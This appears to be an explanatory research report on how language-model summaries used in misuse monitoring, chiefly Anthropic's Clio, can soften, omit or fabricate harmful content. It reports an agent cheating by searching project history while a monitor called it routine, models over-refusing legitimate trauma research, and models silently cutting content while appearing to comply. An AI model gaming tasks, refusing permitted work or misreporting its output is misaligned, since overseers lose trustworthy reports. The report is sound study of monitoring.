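# Whether language-model summaries of conversations preserve or sanitize harmful content

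## How conversation summaries are used to find misuse

The companies behind AI assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini want to know what people use the assistants for, and whether anyone uses them to do harm. One way to find out is to have a language model, the kind of AI system that runs these assistants, write a short description of each conversation, often only a sentence or two, and then to group similar descriptions together. Staff look at the groups and read few of the conversations themselves.

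A conversation summary is a short description of a conversation, and the summarizer is the model that writes it, together with its instructions. The best-documented system that uses these summaries to find misuse is Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations"), which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, made public in December 2024. Clio uses the summaries to group conversations and name the groups, so what it can find depends heavily on whether a summary keeps the harmful part of a conversation.

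### Why companies do not simply read the conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the system, describes three problems with having people read conversations. It raises privacy concerns, because users share sensitive personal and business information with an assistant. It is also hard on reviewers, because the work is repetitive and some of the material is distressing. Finally, users send millions of messages a day, far more than a human team could read.

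Reading a small random sample of conversations would reduce the volume, but a sample mostly shows common uses. It can miss misuse that is rare, or spread over many accounts so that no single conversation looks wrong. Anthropic also tests its models before release and runs classifiers, programs that flag kinds of conversation its staff have defined in advance. Both methods depend on someone having anticipated the problem. Clio instead shows analysts which kinds of conversation exist, and the analysts then decide which look worrying.

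### One conversation, stage by stage

Tamkin and colleagues give several worked examples from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In one, a user asks for a social media caption for a short video called "Why Your Local Small Business Should Be Using Video Marketing". The request is harmless, which makes it a convenient example to trace through the system.

Clio starts from a sample of conversations, usually a random one, though analysts can narrow it first. Before the 2024 US election, for instance, Anthropic asked Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, whether each conversation related to US politics or voting, and ran Clio on those it marked as related.

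The next step extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation such as its language, the number of turns or the user's request. A simple program can count the turns, but for most other facets a model has to read the conversation and answer a question about it. In 2024 that model was again Claude 3 Haiku. For the request facet, the model describes the user's overall request for the assistant, and this description serves as the conversation summary. It is at most two sentences long and always in English. The model is told to leave out names and other proper nouns but to be specific about harm. For the caption, Haiku wrote that the user wanted a social media post for a reel about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses. This is close, but it broadens "video marketing" to "digital marketing".

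Clio then uses a small public model called all-mpnet-base-v2 to turn each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the text's meaning. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, much as nearby towns have similar latitudes and longitudes. A request for a bakery's Instagram caption should be close to the example even if the two summaries share few words, and a question about tax law should be far away. The embedding model receives only the summary, not the conversation. Analysts also decide what counts as similar when they choose the facet. If the summaries describe each user's style of prompting instead of the request, the same conversations get different neighbors.

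To find groups among these points Clio mainly uses k-means, an old and simple algorithm. The analyst picks a number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k provisional centers among the points. It then repeats two steps:

1. Assign every point to the nearest center.
2. Move each center to the average position of the points assigned to it.

When the assignments stop changing, the algorithm stops. In symbols, k-means tries to make this sum small:

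Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of summary i, c(i) is its group, and μ_c(i) is the center of that group. Neither step can increase the sum, so the process settles, though the final grouping may not be the best possible one.

Each resulting group, or cluster, is a set of conversations whose summaries have similar embeddings. Every conversation goes into exactly one cluster, even if it fits none well. Tamkin and colleagues list rare topics among the cases that the method may group badly. In large runs, k, the number of clusters, can reach many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because an abuser could use them to estimate how much coordinated activity could go on without forming its own cluster.

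Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model than Haiku, then describes and names each cluster. It also works only from summaries. It receives 50 drawn at random from the cluster and, for contrast, the 50 outside the cluster that are closest to the cluster's center. From these it writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. The caption request ended up in the cluster named "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics".

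The last stage arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, since there can be thousands of them, too many to scroll through. Clio embeds the cluster names and descriptions and groups them into neighborhoods of about 40. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighborhood, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to the category that fits it best, and renames each category to match its contents. The process repeats until few enough categories remain at the top. The target size of each level is a fixed fraction of the level below, (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1)) for L levels. With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, that fraction is one tenth, which gives levels of 1,000, 100 and 10. The caption request ends up under "Develop digital marketing strategies and content for diverse business needs", a heading too broad to reveal the original message.

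Analysts browse the result as a tree or map and can color it by other facets, including the concern score. A model produces this score by reading the conversation itself and rating from 1 to 5 how harmful it looks.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running the whole process on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per conversation. Using Haiku to read and summarize the conversations accounts for $45, naming the clusters for $3.75, and building the hierarchy for about six cents. Summarizing costs the most because the model has to read every conversation, while the model that names clusters reads only a sample of short texts from each cluster. Sonnet cost twelve times as much per token as Haiku, so using it for the summaries would have cost $540. That is a strong reason to use the smaller model for this step, even though every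 later stage depends on the quality of the summaries.

### Safety runs and usage studies

Anthropic uses Clio for two purposes, with different rules for each. In usage studies, Anthropic examines what people in general do with Claude. The results may go to many employees and, in part, to the public, so Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. A model then audits the remaining cluster descriptions and removes those with private information. Willison (2024), in *Clio*, a commentary on the Clio paper and on an interview with its makers, says the goal is at least 1,000 users per cluster. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper by outside researchers on extracting private information from such systems, gives a much lower example cutoff of 50 chats.

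Those filters would defeat a search for misuse. Ten accounts that cooperate on a fraud would form a cluster too small to keep, and a description specific enough to identify them might fail the audit. Anthropic therefore drops both the minimum cluster size and the audit in safety runs, and lets a small number of authorized staff trace results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues list only the minimum size and the audit as privacy layers that are switched off, so the instruction to leave names and proper nouns out of each summary apparently still applies. The safety runs also include some traffic from Anthropic's API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. The published usage figures exclude that traffic.

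According to Anthropic's announcement of the system, *Clio* (2024), members of the company's Trust and Safety team look for cluster titles, such as "incite hateful behavior", that suggest a violation of its rules. They can then identify the accounts for further review, and a few designated people may read the conversations that a cluster has led them to. At the time of the announcement, Anthropic took no automatic action based on Clio's output.

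The method worked well in late September 2024, when Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many different accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded that they were an automated network producing spam to push pages up in search results, and removed them. A reviewer reading any one of the conversations would have found nothing to report, since many honest businesses want such keywords. A search for exact phrases might also have missed the connection, which Clio could find because it groups requests by meaning.

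The case was also easy to summarize. The summary only had to state that the user wanted keywords on a certain topic, because the harm lay in the repetition across accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report another network, whose accounts used an identical complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. There the content itself broke the rules, so a summary that mentioned only creative writing would have hidden the violation.

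### Similar pipelines in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has kept using Clio. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an academic collaboration with the company, used it to analyze 249,834 conversations from the consumer version of Claude, with facets such as the stakes of the task and the user's politeness. The paper studied general usage rather than misuse. Clio may well have stopped using Claude 3 Haiku to write its summaries, because Tamkin and colleagues planned from the start to move it to the latest Claude models. A 2024 result about Haiku's summaries therefore may not hold for Clio today.

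*Local LLM Version of Anthropic's Hierarchical Conversation Clusterer* (Phylliida, 2025) announced an open-source replication of Clio that runs on a user's own machine, and published its output for about 400,000 conversations. The replication used Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Phylliida cared more about analyzing public data than about privacy, so visitors can open individual conversations and compare them with their summaries, which Clio's ordinary users cannot do.

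A second open-source version, Kura, is for product teams that want to learn which features their customers ask for and where a chatbot fails them. Kura's *API Reference* lists OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini as the default summarizer, though users can substitute other models, and k-means as the default grouping method. The default prompt repeats much of Clio's wording. In a sample record in Kura's *Summarization* guide, a user asks about reading a CSV file, a common format for tables, with pandas, a popular programming library. The summary mentions only "a specific library" and a file format "commonly used for data storage", which is true but doesn't tell a reader which tool the user meant. Kura's default prompt bans proper nouns but also asks for the names of relevant libraries, and this summary left the name out.

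Knop and Liu (2025), researchers at Google, object in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that Clio relies on a model to strip out personal details, which nobody can guarantee. Their framework, Urania, embeds the conversations directly instead of summarizing them first. It extracts a few keywords from each conversation, adds random noise to the keyword counts so that no single conversation can noticeably change the result, and has a language model describe each cluster from the keywords that remain. *Urania* (2025), the underlying paper, uses Google's Gemini to name the broader groups.

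Urania removes the step at which a conversation summary could go wrong, but it is designed to keep only keywords that several users share, so its descriptions are likely to miss an unusual harmful request. Knop and Liu also report that topic coverage fell as they tightened the privacy setting. In one evaluation, language-model judges preferred Urania's descriptions up to 70% of the time over those of a simplified imitation of Clio. But that imitation, like Urania, grouped embeddings of whole conversations, so the comparison reveals little about Clio's own summaries. Knop and Liu call their work a first step, and it remains a research framework.

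*CALLIOPE* (2026), by contrast, keeps the conversation summaries and drops the embeddings. Its evaluation includes two tests of the clusters. In one, a language model receives several summaries from one cluster and one from another, and has to pick out the intruder. In the other, it has to match a group of summaries to the right cluster description. Both are reasonable tests of whether the clusters are coherent, but the model sees only summaries, not the original conversations. If a summarizer described a request for a phishing email as help with business correspondence, the summary would fit among others on that topic, and the cluster could pass both tests.

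## What a faithful summary of a harmful conversation must keep

A summary that describes a phishing email as business correspondence has failed, but other cases are harder to judge. A summary can hide what the user was doing without saying anything false. It can also describe a dangerous request precisely in very mild language. We need a definition of fidelity to decide which summaries are good enough, and existing research on summarization provides most of it.

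### True, complete, concise and specific

Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, describe a method for grading summaries with a language model. They grade three dimensions:

- Faithfulness: the summary doesn't distort the source text or add anything that a reader couldn't infer from it.
- Completeness: the summary includes all the key facts.
- Conciseness: the summary leaves out everything else.

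A key fact is a short sentence that states one important piece of information. Completeness and conciseness both depend on the list of key facts, so someone has to decide which facts belong on it. A model can draw up the list, but Song and colleagues think people do it best because they understand the priorities of a field such as medicine or sales. Like those fields, misuse monitoring has its own priorities.

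A vague summary can still pass these checks. Suppose a user asks how to make a nerve agent at home, and the summary is "The user asked a chemistry question." That is true and concise, and it also counts as complete if the list of key facts contains only "The user asked about chemistry." Monitoring therefore needs a fourth dimension, specificity, which means enough detail for a reader to recognize the harm without opening the conversation. When Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's cluster titles by hand, the most common fault in the titles for flagged conversations was that they were too generic about the type of harm.

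Fidelity is how well a summary keeps what its purpose requires: true statements, the important facts and enough detail to recognize the harm. For example, "help with family finances" is specific enough for a study that counts how many people ask Claude about money, but too vague for an investigator looking for financial abuse.

Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, applied a standard of this kind to another Anthropic system, which summarizes what Claude does when it operates a computer. Staff compared summaries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original interactions and rated their accuracy and completeness on a four-point scale. The second-best grade, "Mostly", allowed minor flaws but still counted as a pass. By that measure, 96% of the summaries were accurate enough to judge harm and 98% were complete enough. The raters did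 not grade specificity separately, though a summary too vague to judge should have lost marks for completeness.

### What a monitor needs to know

For misuse monitoring, the key facts are what the user requested, whom or what the request targets, what purpose the user gave, and whether the assistant complied. A request for a persuasive message seems ordinary unless the reader knows that the target is a confused relative with savings. A stated purpose can expose a harmful plan or explain an odd request. Many conversations lack a target or a stated purpose, and their summaries should not invent one.

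Whether the assistant complied is easy to overlook, because the request usually looks like the harmful part. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) shows why this matters. It tests monitors, which are programs that read a transcript and flag harm. In one set of transcripts, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) uses a tool such as an email inbox, which returns text containing a malicious instruction. Sometimes the agent obeys the instruction, and sometimes it refuses and finishes the user's task, but the instruction appears in the transcript in both cases.

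Pramod and colleagues measured how often a monitor scores a harmful transcript above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation reached 0.52, and monitors that judged the agent's actions reached 0.99. The monitors read full transcripts, most of which were partly simulated by a model, so the figures don't carry over to summaries of chats. But someone who reads a summary without the assistant's response is in much the same position as the monitors that judged content. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026), a tool for reviewing the behavior of AI agents, guards against a related error. Its prompt for summarizing an agent's action forbids the model to describe a failed action as a success.

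Clio's instructions are mixed on whether a summary should include the assistant's response. One of the three example answers in its prompt is "The user asked how to make Anthrax and the AI system refused the requests", which covers both sides of the exchange. For the request facet, however, Clio starts the model's answer with "The user's overall request for the assistant is to", which probably makes the model less likely to add what the assistant did. None of the six WildChat summaries that Tamkin and colleagues print shows whether the assistant complied. Clio can record refusals as a separate facet, where an analyst can still find this information.

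### Harmful wording and harmful acts

The anthrax example contains no insult, threat or obscenity. A program that measures how toxic a text sounds would probably give it a low score, even though it identifies a request for a biological weapon. Such a summary should use neutral language. *What's Taboo for You?* (2025) examines how offensive words are lost in paraphrase. A conversation can lose those words and still keep its harmful request, so a drop in toxicity between conversation and summary doesn't show that the summary has lost the harm.

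The opposite mistake is to treat offensive language as a harmful act. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers asked language models to find themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. On average the models refused 44% of the requests, most often because of graphic descriptions. A racial slur in an interview almost guaranteed a refusal, even though the speakers were not using it to demean anyone. The survivors were describing what had happened to them, and the researchers had told the models that the work was research.

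Harmful acts can also come in kind words, and a scam that depends on affection usually does.

### One conversation and five summaries

In an invented example, a user asks how daily limits on bank transfers work, and the assistant explains. The user then mentions an 84-year-old aunt with about $60,000 in savings and asks for five text messages that will make her feel guilty and afraid of being left alone, so that she hands over the money within the week. The assistant writes all five messages, which are warm in tone and full of concern for her health.

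| Type | Summary |
|---|---|
| Faithful | The user asked for messages that use guilt and fear to pressure an elderly relative into handing over savings, and the assistant wrote them. |
| Softening | The user asked for help communicating with a family member about finances. |
| Omission | The user asked how daily limits on bank transfers work, and the assistant explained them. |
| Summarizer refusal | I can't summarize content about the financial exploitation of a vulnerable person. |
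| Fabrication | The user asked for messages to pressure an elderly relative into handing over savings, and the assistant declined. |

The faithful summary leaves out the sum, the deadline and the question about transfer limits. All three would interest an investigator, but a reader can recognize the harm without them, and Clio allows only two sentences.

Softening means describing a harmful request in milder or vaguer words. The softened summary here contains nothing false, since the aunt is a family member and savings are a matter of finances. But it omits the pressure, the aunt's age and the fact that the user wants her money. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), which compares advice from language models with advice from an online community, gives some reason to expect this kind of language from a model. One post described a partner who tracked the writer's location and restricted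 her friendships. The top community reply called it "textbook abuse" and told her to leave, while the model suggested an open conversation about how his behavior made her feel. Giving advice is a different task from summarizing, so this only makes it plausible that a model would write the softened summary.

An omission leaves out a harmful request, act or detail. The example is again true, and even specific, but it covers only the harmless part of the conversation. Omission can be hard to tell apart from softening, because vague words often drop a detail. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026), which classifies ways that language software can make people's experiences disappear, uses the phrase "officer-involved shooting" in a news summary as an example of removed information. The phrase mentions the officer and the shooting but leaves out who fired. Softening and omission both sanitize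 a conversation, meaning that they make it look less harmful than it was, whether or not anyone intended it.

A summarizer refusal occurs when the model asked to summarize a conversation declines because of its content. This is separate from a refusal by the assistant inside the conversation, which a good summary should record. The summarizer refusal in the table is easy to recognize, but *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) documents less obvious refusals. Asked to repeat a Wikipedia passage that listed people accused of sexual harassment or assault, a model declined and offered a "neutral overview". In other cases, models cut or replaced material while appearing to comply in full. If a summarizer did this, its summary would omit or soften content, and readers would not know that the model had refused part of the task.

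A fabrication is a statement that the conversation doesn't support. The last summary in the table gets the request, the target and the purpose right, and only its final word is wrong. That error is serious because a reader would conclude that the safeguards had worked and might put off reviewing the account, while the user already has the messages. The rest of the summary is so specific that a reader would see no reason to check it.

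### Cases that strain the definitions

A summary of violent fiction should say that the user asked for fiction and what the fiction contains. A crime novelist would look like a murderer if the summary left out the request for fiction, but a summary that mentioned only the request would hide violations like those of the explicit role-play network that Clio found. Tamkin and colleagues found a cluster whose title states both: "write an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content". Anthropic's classifiers had flagged 60% of the conversations in that cluster but only 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, although Clio's concern scores were high for both. The same classifiers wrongly flagged the combat statistics of characters in Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy game. A summary should also mention any part of a story that could be used outside it, such as a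 character's working recipe for explosives.

A summary can also repeat a user's euphemism accurately and miss its meaning, as it might if the user in the savings example had asked for help making an aunt "more generous". Tamkin and colleagues list slang, sarcasm and other implicit information among the things Clio's summarizer may misread. The rest of the conversation often makes the meaning clear. If the assistant's messages threaten the aunt with loneliness, the summary can describe them without interpreting the request. If the meaning remains unclear, the summary should keep the user's wording rather than replace it with something innocent or criminal.

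Security questions are often ambiguous even when the user speaks plainly. Network administrators and attackers both want to know how to scan for open ports, the points at which a computer accepts connections. Summarizing such a question as "the user asked how to hack a network" implies a crime the user didn't mention, while "the user asked a networking question" leaves out the technique. A faithful summary names the scan, whose network it was if the user mentioned that, and any permission the user described. Since the summarizer can't verify the permission, it should attribute it to the user in neutral words, such as "the user said they managed the network." *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), a checklist for judging summaries of medical records, warns against "claims" and "insists" because they suggest that the speaker is lying.

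Removing a name for privacy usually loses little important information. "An elderly relative" conveys the harm as well as the aunt's name would, and "a national politician" is enough to show that a threat is serious. But an analyst can't tell from such summaries whether forty accounts are threatening the same politician. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their privacy measures may hide some important clusters, including some about public figures and organizations. A privacy rule can also remove too much, as when Kura's sample summary dropped the name of a programming library. If a summarizer dropped the name of a poison or weapon in the same way, it would remove the most important fact for monitoring.

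A summary can also be more alarming than its conversation. Suppose someone asks how to raise the subject of power of attorney with a father who has dementia, and the summary reads, "The user sought control of a vulnerable relative's money." The summary has fabricated that aim, and a test that looked only for lost harm would miss it. The medical checklist includes a useful precaution, which is to check for stigmatizing language separately in the original note and in the summary. Both results are needed to tell whether the summarizer added the stigma or found it in the note. In monitoring, innocent people could be investigated because of a fabricated summary, or lose their accounts if a company acts on clusters automatically.

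### How much intent a summary should infer

Most of these cases depend on the user's intent, and designers of monitoring systems disagree about how much of it a summary should contain. Clio prompts its summarizer to "assume neither good nor bad faith", and repeats the phrase in its prompts for naming clusters. The rule protects people with an innocent reason for a strange request, such as the novelist and the network administrator. It also makes sense because, as Tamkin and colleagues concede, Clio cannot determine intentions with certainty and users may misrepresent theirs. If the summarizer recorded a wrong guess as fact, the later stages could not correct it.

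The rule may hide harm when the user never states a purpose. Suppose the user had only asked for five messages telling the aunt that nobody will visit her unless she transfers the money. A model might treat the mildest description as the neutral one and write "messages asking a relative to transfer money," which assumes no bad faith but omits the threat. The threat is part of the messages whatever the user's motive, so a summarizer can describe it without guessing at anyone's character.

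Sumers and colleagues instead told their summarizer to capture the user's intent and any real-world outcomes. Their example is a user who has Claude click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks, and a description of the click alone fits both. Their system can tolerate more guesswork than Clio because it usually gathers the summaries of a single user's interactions, up to hundreds at a time, so the other interactions can confirm or undercut a guess about any one. It also cites representative interactions, which reviewers then check.

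Some evidence supports this approach. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested the same two-stage summarization on agents given malicious tasks, and the method raised the share of those tasks that a monitor caught. The gain was larger with Claude 4 Sonnet as the monitor than with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the comparison tested the whole method, so it didn't measure how much the instruction to record intent contributed.

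Asking a model to infer intent can also sanitize a summary, because the model may supply the most ordinary motive. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a step in which a coding agent searched a project's history, where it could find the answer to the problem it was supposed to solve. The model rated the step as unsuspicious and called it "a routine investigation step". It recognized the cheating only after the researchers gave it a report of the loophole.

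Zhong and colleagues' own summaries include an inferred motivation, in about ten words, but they use "intent" to mean the function of an action, such as finding a definition in a program. A human reviewer decides whether the action was acceptable. The same distinction applies to the savings conversation. "Messages that use guilt and fear to obtain an elderly relative's savings" describes what the messages are for, and the conversation supports every word. "The user is defrauding a relative" is a judgment that could be wrong if, for example, the aunt owes the user the money.

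*Magnet* (2026), a paper on misuse spread over many separate sessions, proposes that monitors track what a user has gradually become able to do, rather than the user's intent. This would suit plans split into requests that each look harmless. Each summary would then have to record exactly what the assistant had supplied.

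## Softened wording

Language models often replace offensive words with milder ones when they rewrite a text, even without being asked. The most direct measurement comes from models' paraphrases of single sentences. Tests on summaries have used news, interviews and care records rather than conversations with an assistant, and their results are less consistent.

### Slurs and slang in paraphrase

In *What's Taboo for You?*, published in July 2025, Alfio Ferrara and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o mini tones down language by default. They collected 599 slurs and slang expressions from dictionaries, with an emphasis on racist, homophobic, transphobic and misogynistic terms. For each expression, they took up to 45 sentences from a large collection of English web pages, for a total of 23,347 sentences of 3 to 40 words. The model paraphrased each sentence three times. The prompt asked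 only for a paraphrase and didn't mention style or offensive language.

One of the original sentences opens with a homophobic slur as a greeting and then asks, in crude terms, about the risk of HIV from oral sex. All three paraphrases kept the question about HIV but dropped the slur, and two also described the sex act in more clinical terms.

To measure the change in wording, the researchers recruited ten native English speakers with research or teaching experience in linguistics. They sampled 1,250 originals with one paraphrase of each and assigned every sentence to two raters, who didn't know which sentences were paraphrases. The raters scored each sentence as formal or polite (1), informal (2), derogatory (3) or taboo (4). Derogatory sentences insult or demean someone, while taboo sentences use obscene or forbidden words. The researchers obtained ratings for 2,269 of the 2,500 sentences.

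They then calculated an average sensitivity shift for the originals at each level c:

Δ_c = (1 / Σᵢ mᵢ) Σᵢ Σⱼ (ĉᵢⱼ − cᵢ)

In the formula, i runs over the original sentences at level c, cᵢ is the level of sentence i, mᵢ is the number of its paraphrases, and ĉᵢⱼ is the level of its paraphrase j. The formula subtracts the original's level from the level of each paraphrase and averages the differences. Suppose two taboo sentences are both at level 4. One has paraphrases at levels 2 and 3, and the other has a single paraphrase at level 4. The differences are −2, −1 and 0, so the average shift is −1. A negative shift means milder wording on average, though one paraphrase in this example is as offensive as its original.

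The experts' ratings fell most for the most offensive sentences:

| Level of the original | Average shift | Share of paraphrases at the same level |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | +0.16 | 87.1% |
| Informal | −0.38 | 51.8% |
| Derogatory | −0.87 | 37.9% |
| Taboo | −1.7 | 15.6% |

Ferrara and colleagues treat an average shift of less than half a level as negligible. By that rule, only the derogatory and taboo sentences shifted, falling by about one and two levels respectively. Of the taboo sentences, 51.6% became informal. Of the derogatory ones, 58.9% became informal or polite, but more than a third stayed derogatory.

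Some of the drop for taboo sentences probably comes from the scale. Taboo is the highest level, so if raters sometimes disagree, a second rating of equally offensive text will be lower on average. Random disagreement alone would make upward and downward moves equally common, but the researchers ran a statistical test and found that downward moves were much more common (p < 0.0001). The model did soften the sentences, but perhaps by less than 1.7 levels.

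GPT-4o mini directly refused only 232 of the 70,041 paraphrases, or about one in 300, so softening was far more common than refusal in this test. The ratio could easily differ for another model. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), a project on rewriting toxic text, used GPT-4o mini because it refused less often than the larger GPT-4o in preliminary tests.

Ferrara and colleagues also tested whether six small open language models and six traditional text classifiers could replace the human raters. The best of the twelve agreed with the experts on only 55% of sentences. For taboo originals, the language models' estimates of the average shift ranged from −0.60 to −2.33. Several of these models tended to rate a paraphrase at the same level as its original. A company that used such a model to check its summaries for softening might therefore detect very little of it.

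### What the paraphrases leave open

The researchers acknowledge that they used a single collection of web text, that the raters' preconceptions may have affected the results, and that more ratings would have made the results more robust. Other limitations make it harder to apply the findings to misuse monitoring. The model paraphrased isolated sentences instead of summarizing conversations. It was also one small model from 2024, and Anthropic has never reported using it in Clio.

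The study also measured offensive wording rather than harmful acts, so the figure of 1.7 levels doesn't show how often a model's summary obscures what a user wanted.

Research on translation gives some reason to think that harmful content can survive a rewrite. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), researchers at Meta and two universities translated toxic posts and comments into English before running a toxicity detector. Their translators included GPT-4o, two small open language models and a dedicated translation system. In 13 of 16 languages, the best combination of translator and English detector beat the best original-language detector that had not been trained on similar data. This would have been very hard if translation had regularly removed the offensive content. Still, the comparison shows only that enough toxicity survived for this method to beat a fairly weak alternative. Summarizers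 also have to drop most of a conversation, whereas translators normally try to preserve the whole sentence.

Newer models don't always make language milder either. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The models roughly doubled both positive and negative emotional language. If they generally softened text, the negative words should have become rarer.

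But a text can gain emotional words and still lose serious details. One student mentioned "the death of an Arizona woman at the hands of a self-driving Uber". GPT-5 mini changed this to "the fatal Arizona collision involving an autonomous Uber". The new wording still says that someone died, but it omits the woman and the suggestion that the car killed her. The model made this change during a general revision, where rewording was allowed. A count of emotional words would probably have missed the omission.

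### Tone and framing in summaries

Several studies have compared the tone of summaries with that of their sources. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. The models, all old by now, were GPT-3.5 Turbo, two small versions of Llama 3 and Phi-3 mini. GPT-4o mini labeled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the summary's label differed from its source's in 21.86% of cases.

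Depending on the model, 8.9% to 13.1% of interview summaries were neutral when the interview was negative, and 7.3% to 8.6% were negative when the interview was neutral. Overall, every model wrote fewer negative summaries than there were negative interviews, but the difference was only 10 to 64 per thousand. Summaries of reviews lost praise more often than criticism. On this evidence, the models softened interviews slightly on balance and often made opinions more neutral, including favorable ones. A model assigned the labels, so some of the apparent changes may be labeling errors.

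Even a perfect measure of sentiment would be a poor guide to sanitizing, since a faithful summary of the warm messages in the savings example would be grim. One remedy that Alessa and colleagues tested lowers the probability that the model chooses words associated with negative sentiment, which would make such a summary harder to write. That may suit a news summary that is too gloomy, but a monitor needs words like "threaten" and "exploit".

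Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, examined news summaries by 27 models for framing, which is the way a text guides its reader's interpretation through what it emphasizes and omits. The models often framed events more than human writers did, with large differences between topics and training methods. This shows that a model's choice of emphasis can differ from a person's. The measure records only whether framing is present, so it does not distinguish summaries that make an event seem more alarming from those that make it seem less so.

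*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) found that larger models did not consistently preserve sentiment better than smaller ones. The researchers had models summarize several news articles at once and measured how far the summaries departed from the articles' sentiment toward the people and organizations in them, so a lower score is better. Google's Gemma 3 improved from 0.342 in its smallest version to 0.287 in its second-largest, but the largest scored 0.296. Meta's Llama 3 scored 0.300 in its smallest version and 0.309 in its largest, which has about 70 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Again, the articles were about political news, not misuse.

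### Violence, abuse and illness

The closest evidence on serious harm comes from interviews with people about their own lives. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) used three small open models from 2024 to summarize the part of each interview in which the participant divides their life into chapters. This part averaged about 3,500 words, so the models had to compress far more than GPT-4o mini did with single sentences. Three psychology research students who already worked with the interviews read eight of them in full and commented on the summaries.

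Subbiah and colleagues repeatedly observed that the models left out or glossed over events of great emotional weight. One summary reported the murder of a participant's father in a matter-of-fact way. Summaries of another interview consistently left out a brother's death, and the models entirely omitted a woman's detailed account of being molested as a child. They also found that the models shifted toward an overly positive framing. Across the interviews, the models most often identified resilience, family and personal growth as values.

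The flat sentence "The user's father was murdered" may be good enough for a monitor because it contains the important fact, though not for a psychologist who wants the emotion. Leaving out the abuse is much more worrying, because no reader could recover it from the summary.

The prompt may have contributed to the positive tone. Its instructions to focus on how the person finds meaning in life and to list the person's core values could encourage the model to write about resilience. Clio's prompt, by contrast, includes an instruction to be specific about harm. The students who evaluated the summaries also believed at first that the summaries covered the whole interview, so the researchers dropped the questions about omissions and removed the comments that didn't apply to the life chapters. The pattern remained, but the study gives no rate at which the models softened or omitted such events.

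Some of the errors made people look worse. A Black participant described growing up with little exposure to positive interactions with white people, and a model interpreted this as "hatred for white people". Another summary presented a man's entire life as revolving around addiction, although he had first described his success at school. A summarizer that errs in both directions could hide one user's harmful request and make another user look dangerous.

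Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, better isolated softening by making a male and a female version of social workers' notes on each of 617 older people in London. Four models then summarized both versions. The two versions described the same needs and differed only in gender, so if the summary for the woman was vaguer, the difference had to come from the model.

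Gemma, a small Google model released in 2024, often produced such differences. In one pair of summaries, the man received hospital treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". In another, the man's summary mentioned a serious fall and a fractured neck bone, while the woman's mentioned only her current situation and healthcare needs. Gemma used the word "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them in reference to men.

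"Health complications" is true but, like the softened summary in the savings example, omits the detail a reader would act on. Rickman is concerned that women might receive less care if staff rely on such summaries. In monitoring, a similarly vague phrase could put a dangerous conversation at the bottom of a reviewer's list.

Meta's Llama 3, released the same year, showed no significant gender differences, so this kind of softening varies between models of similar age and size. Llama 3 may still have left out details, since it could have been equally vague about men and women. The study excluded notes that mentioned domestic violence because changing the person's gender might have changed the situation, so its findings cover illness and disability but not abuse.

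### Why models might soften

Researchers most often suggest safety training as the cause. Developers train assistants to avoid harmful language, partly by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, and a model might also avoid such language when it describes someone else's words. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that this training causes the softening they measured, and Subbiah and colleagues mention it as a possible reason for the missing account of child abuse. Neither group tested the explanation, which would require giving the same texts to two versions of one model, one with safety training and one without.

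*Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (2026) compares successive OpenAI models. The researchers collected free completions of prompts about demographic groups and sorted the text into topics. Fifteen topics had "rape" or "raped" among their eight most characteristic words. All of them came from older models, between GPT-2 and text-davinci-003, and none from GPT-4 or GPT-5. This is consistent with safety training removing explicit language about sexual violence, but the newer models also differ in size and training data. A model that never brings up rape on its own might also still report it accurately when a user has mentioned it.

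Further training can change how a model handles toxic text. *Translate, then Detect* reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused fewer toxic inputs after additional training on translation. The study compared the two versions directly, which makes it a better experiment than a comparison across model generations, but it examined refusals and toxicity detection and didn't measure softening in the translations.

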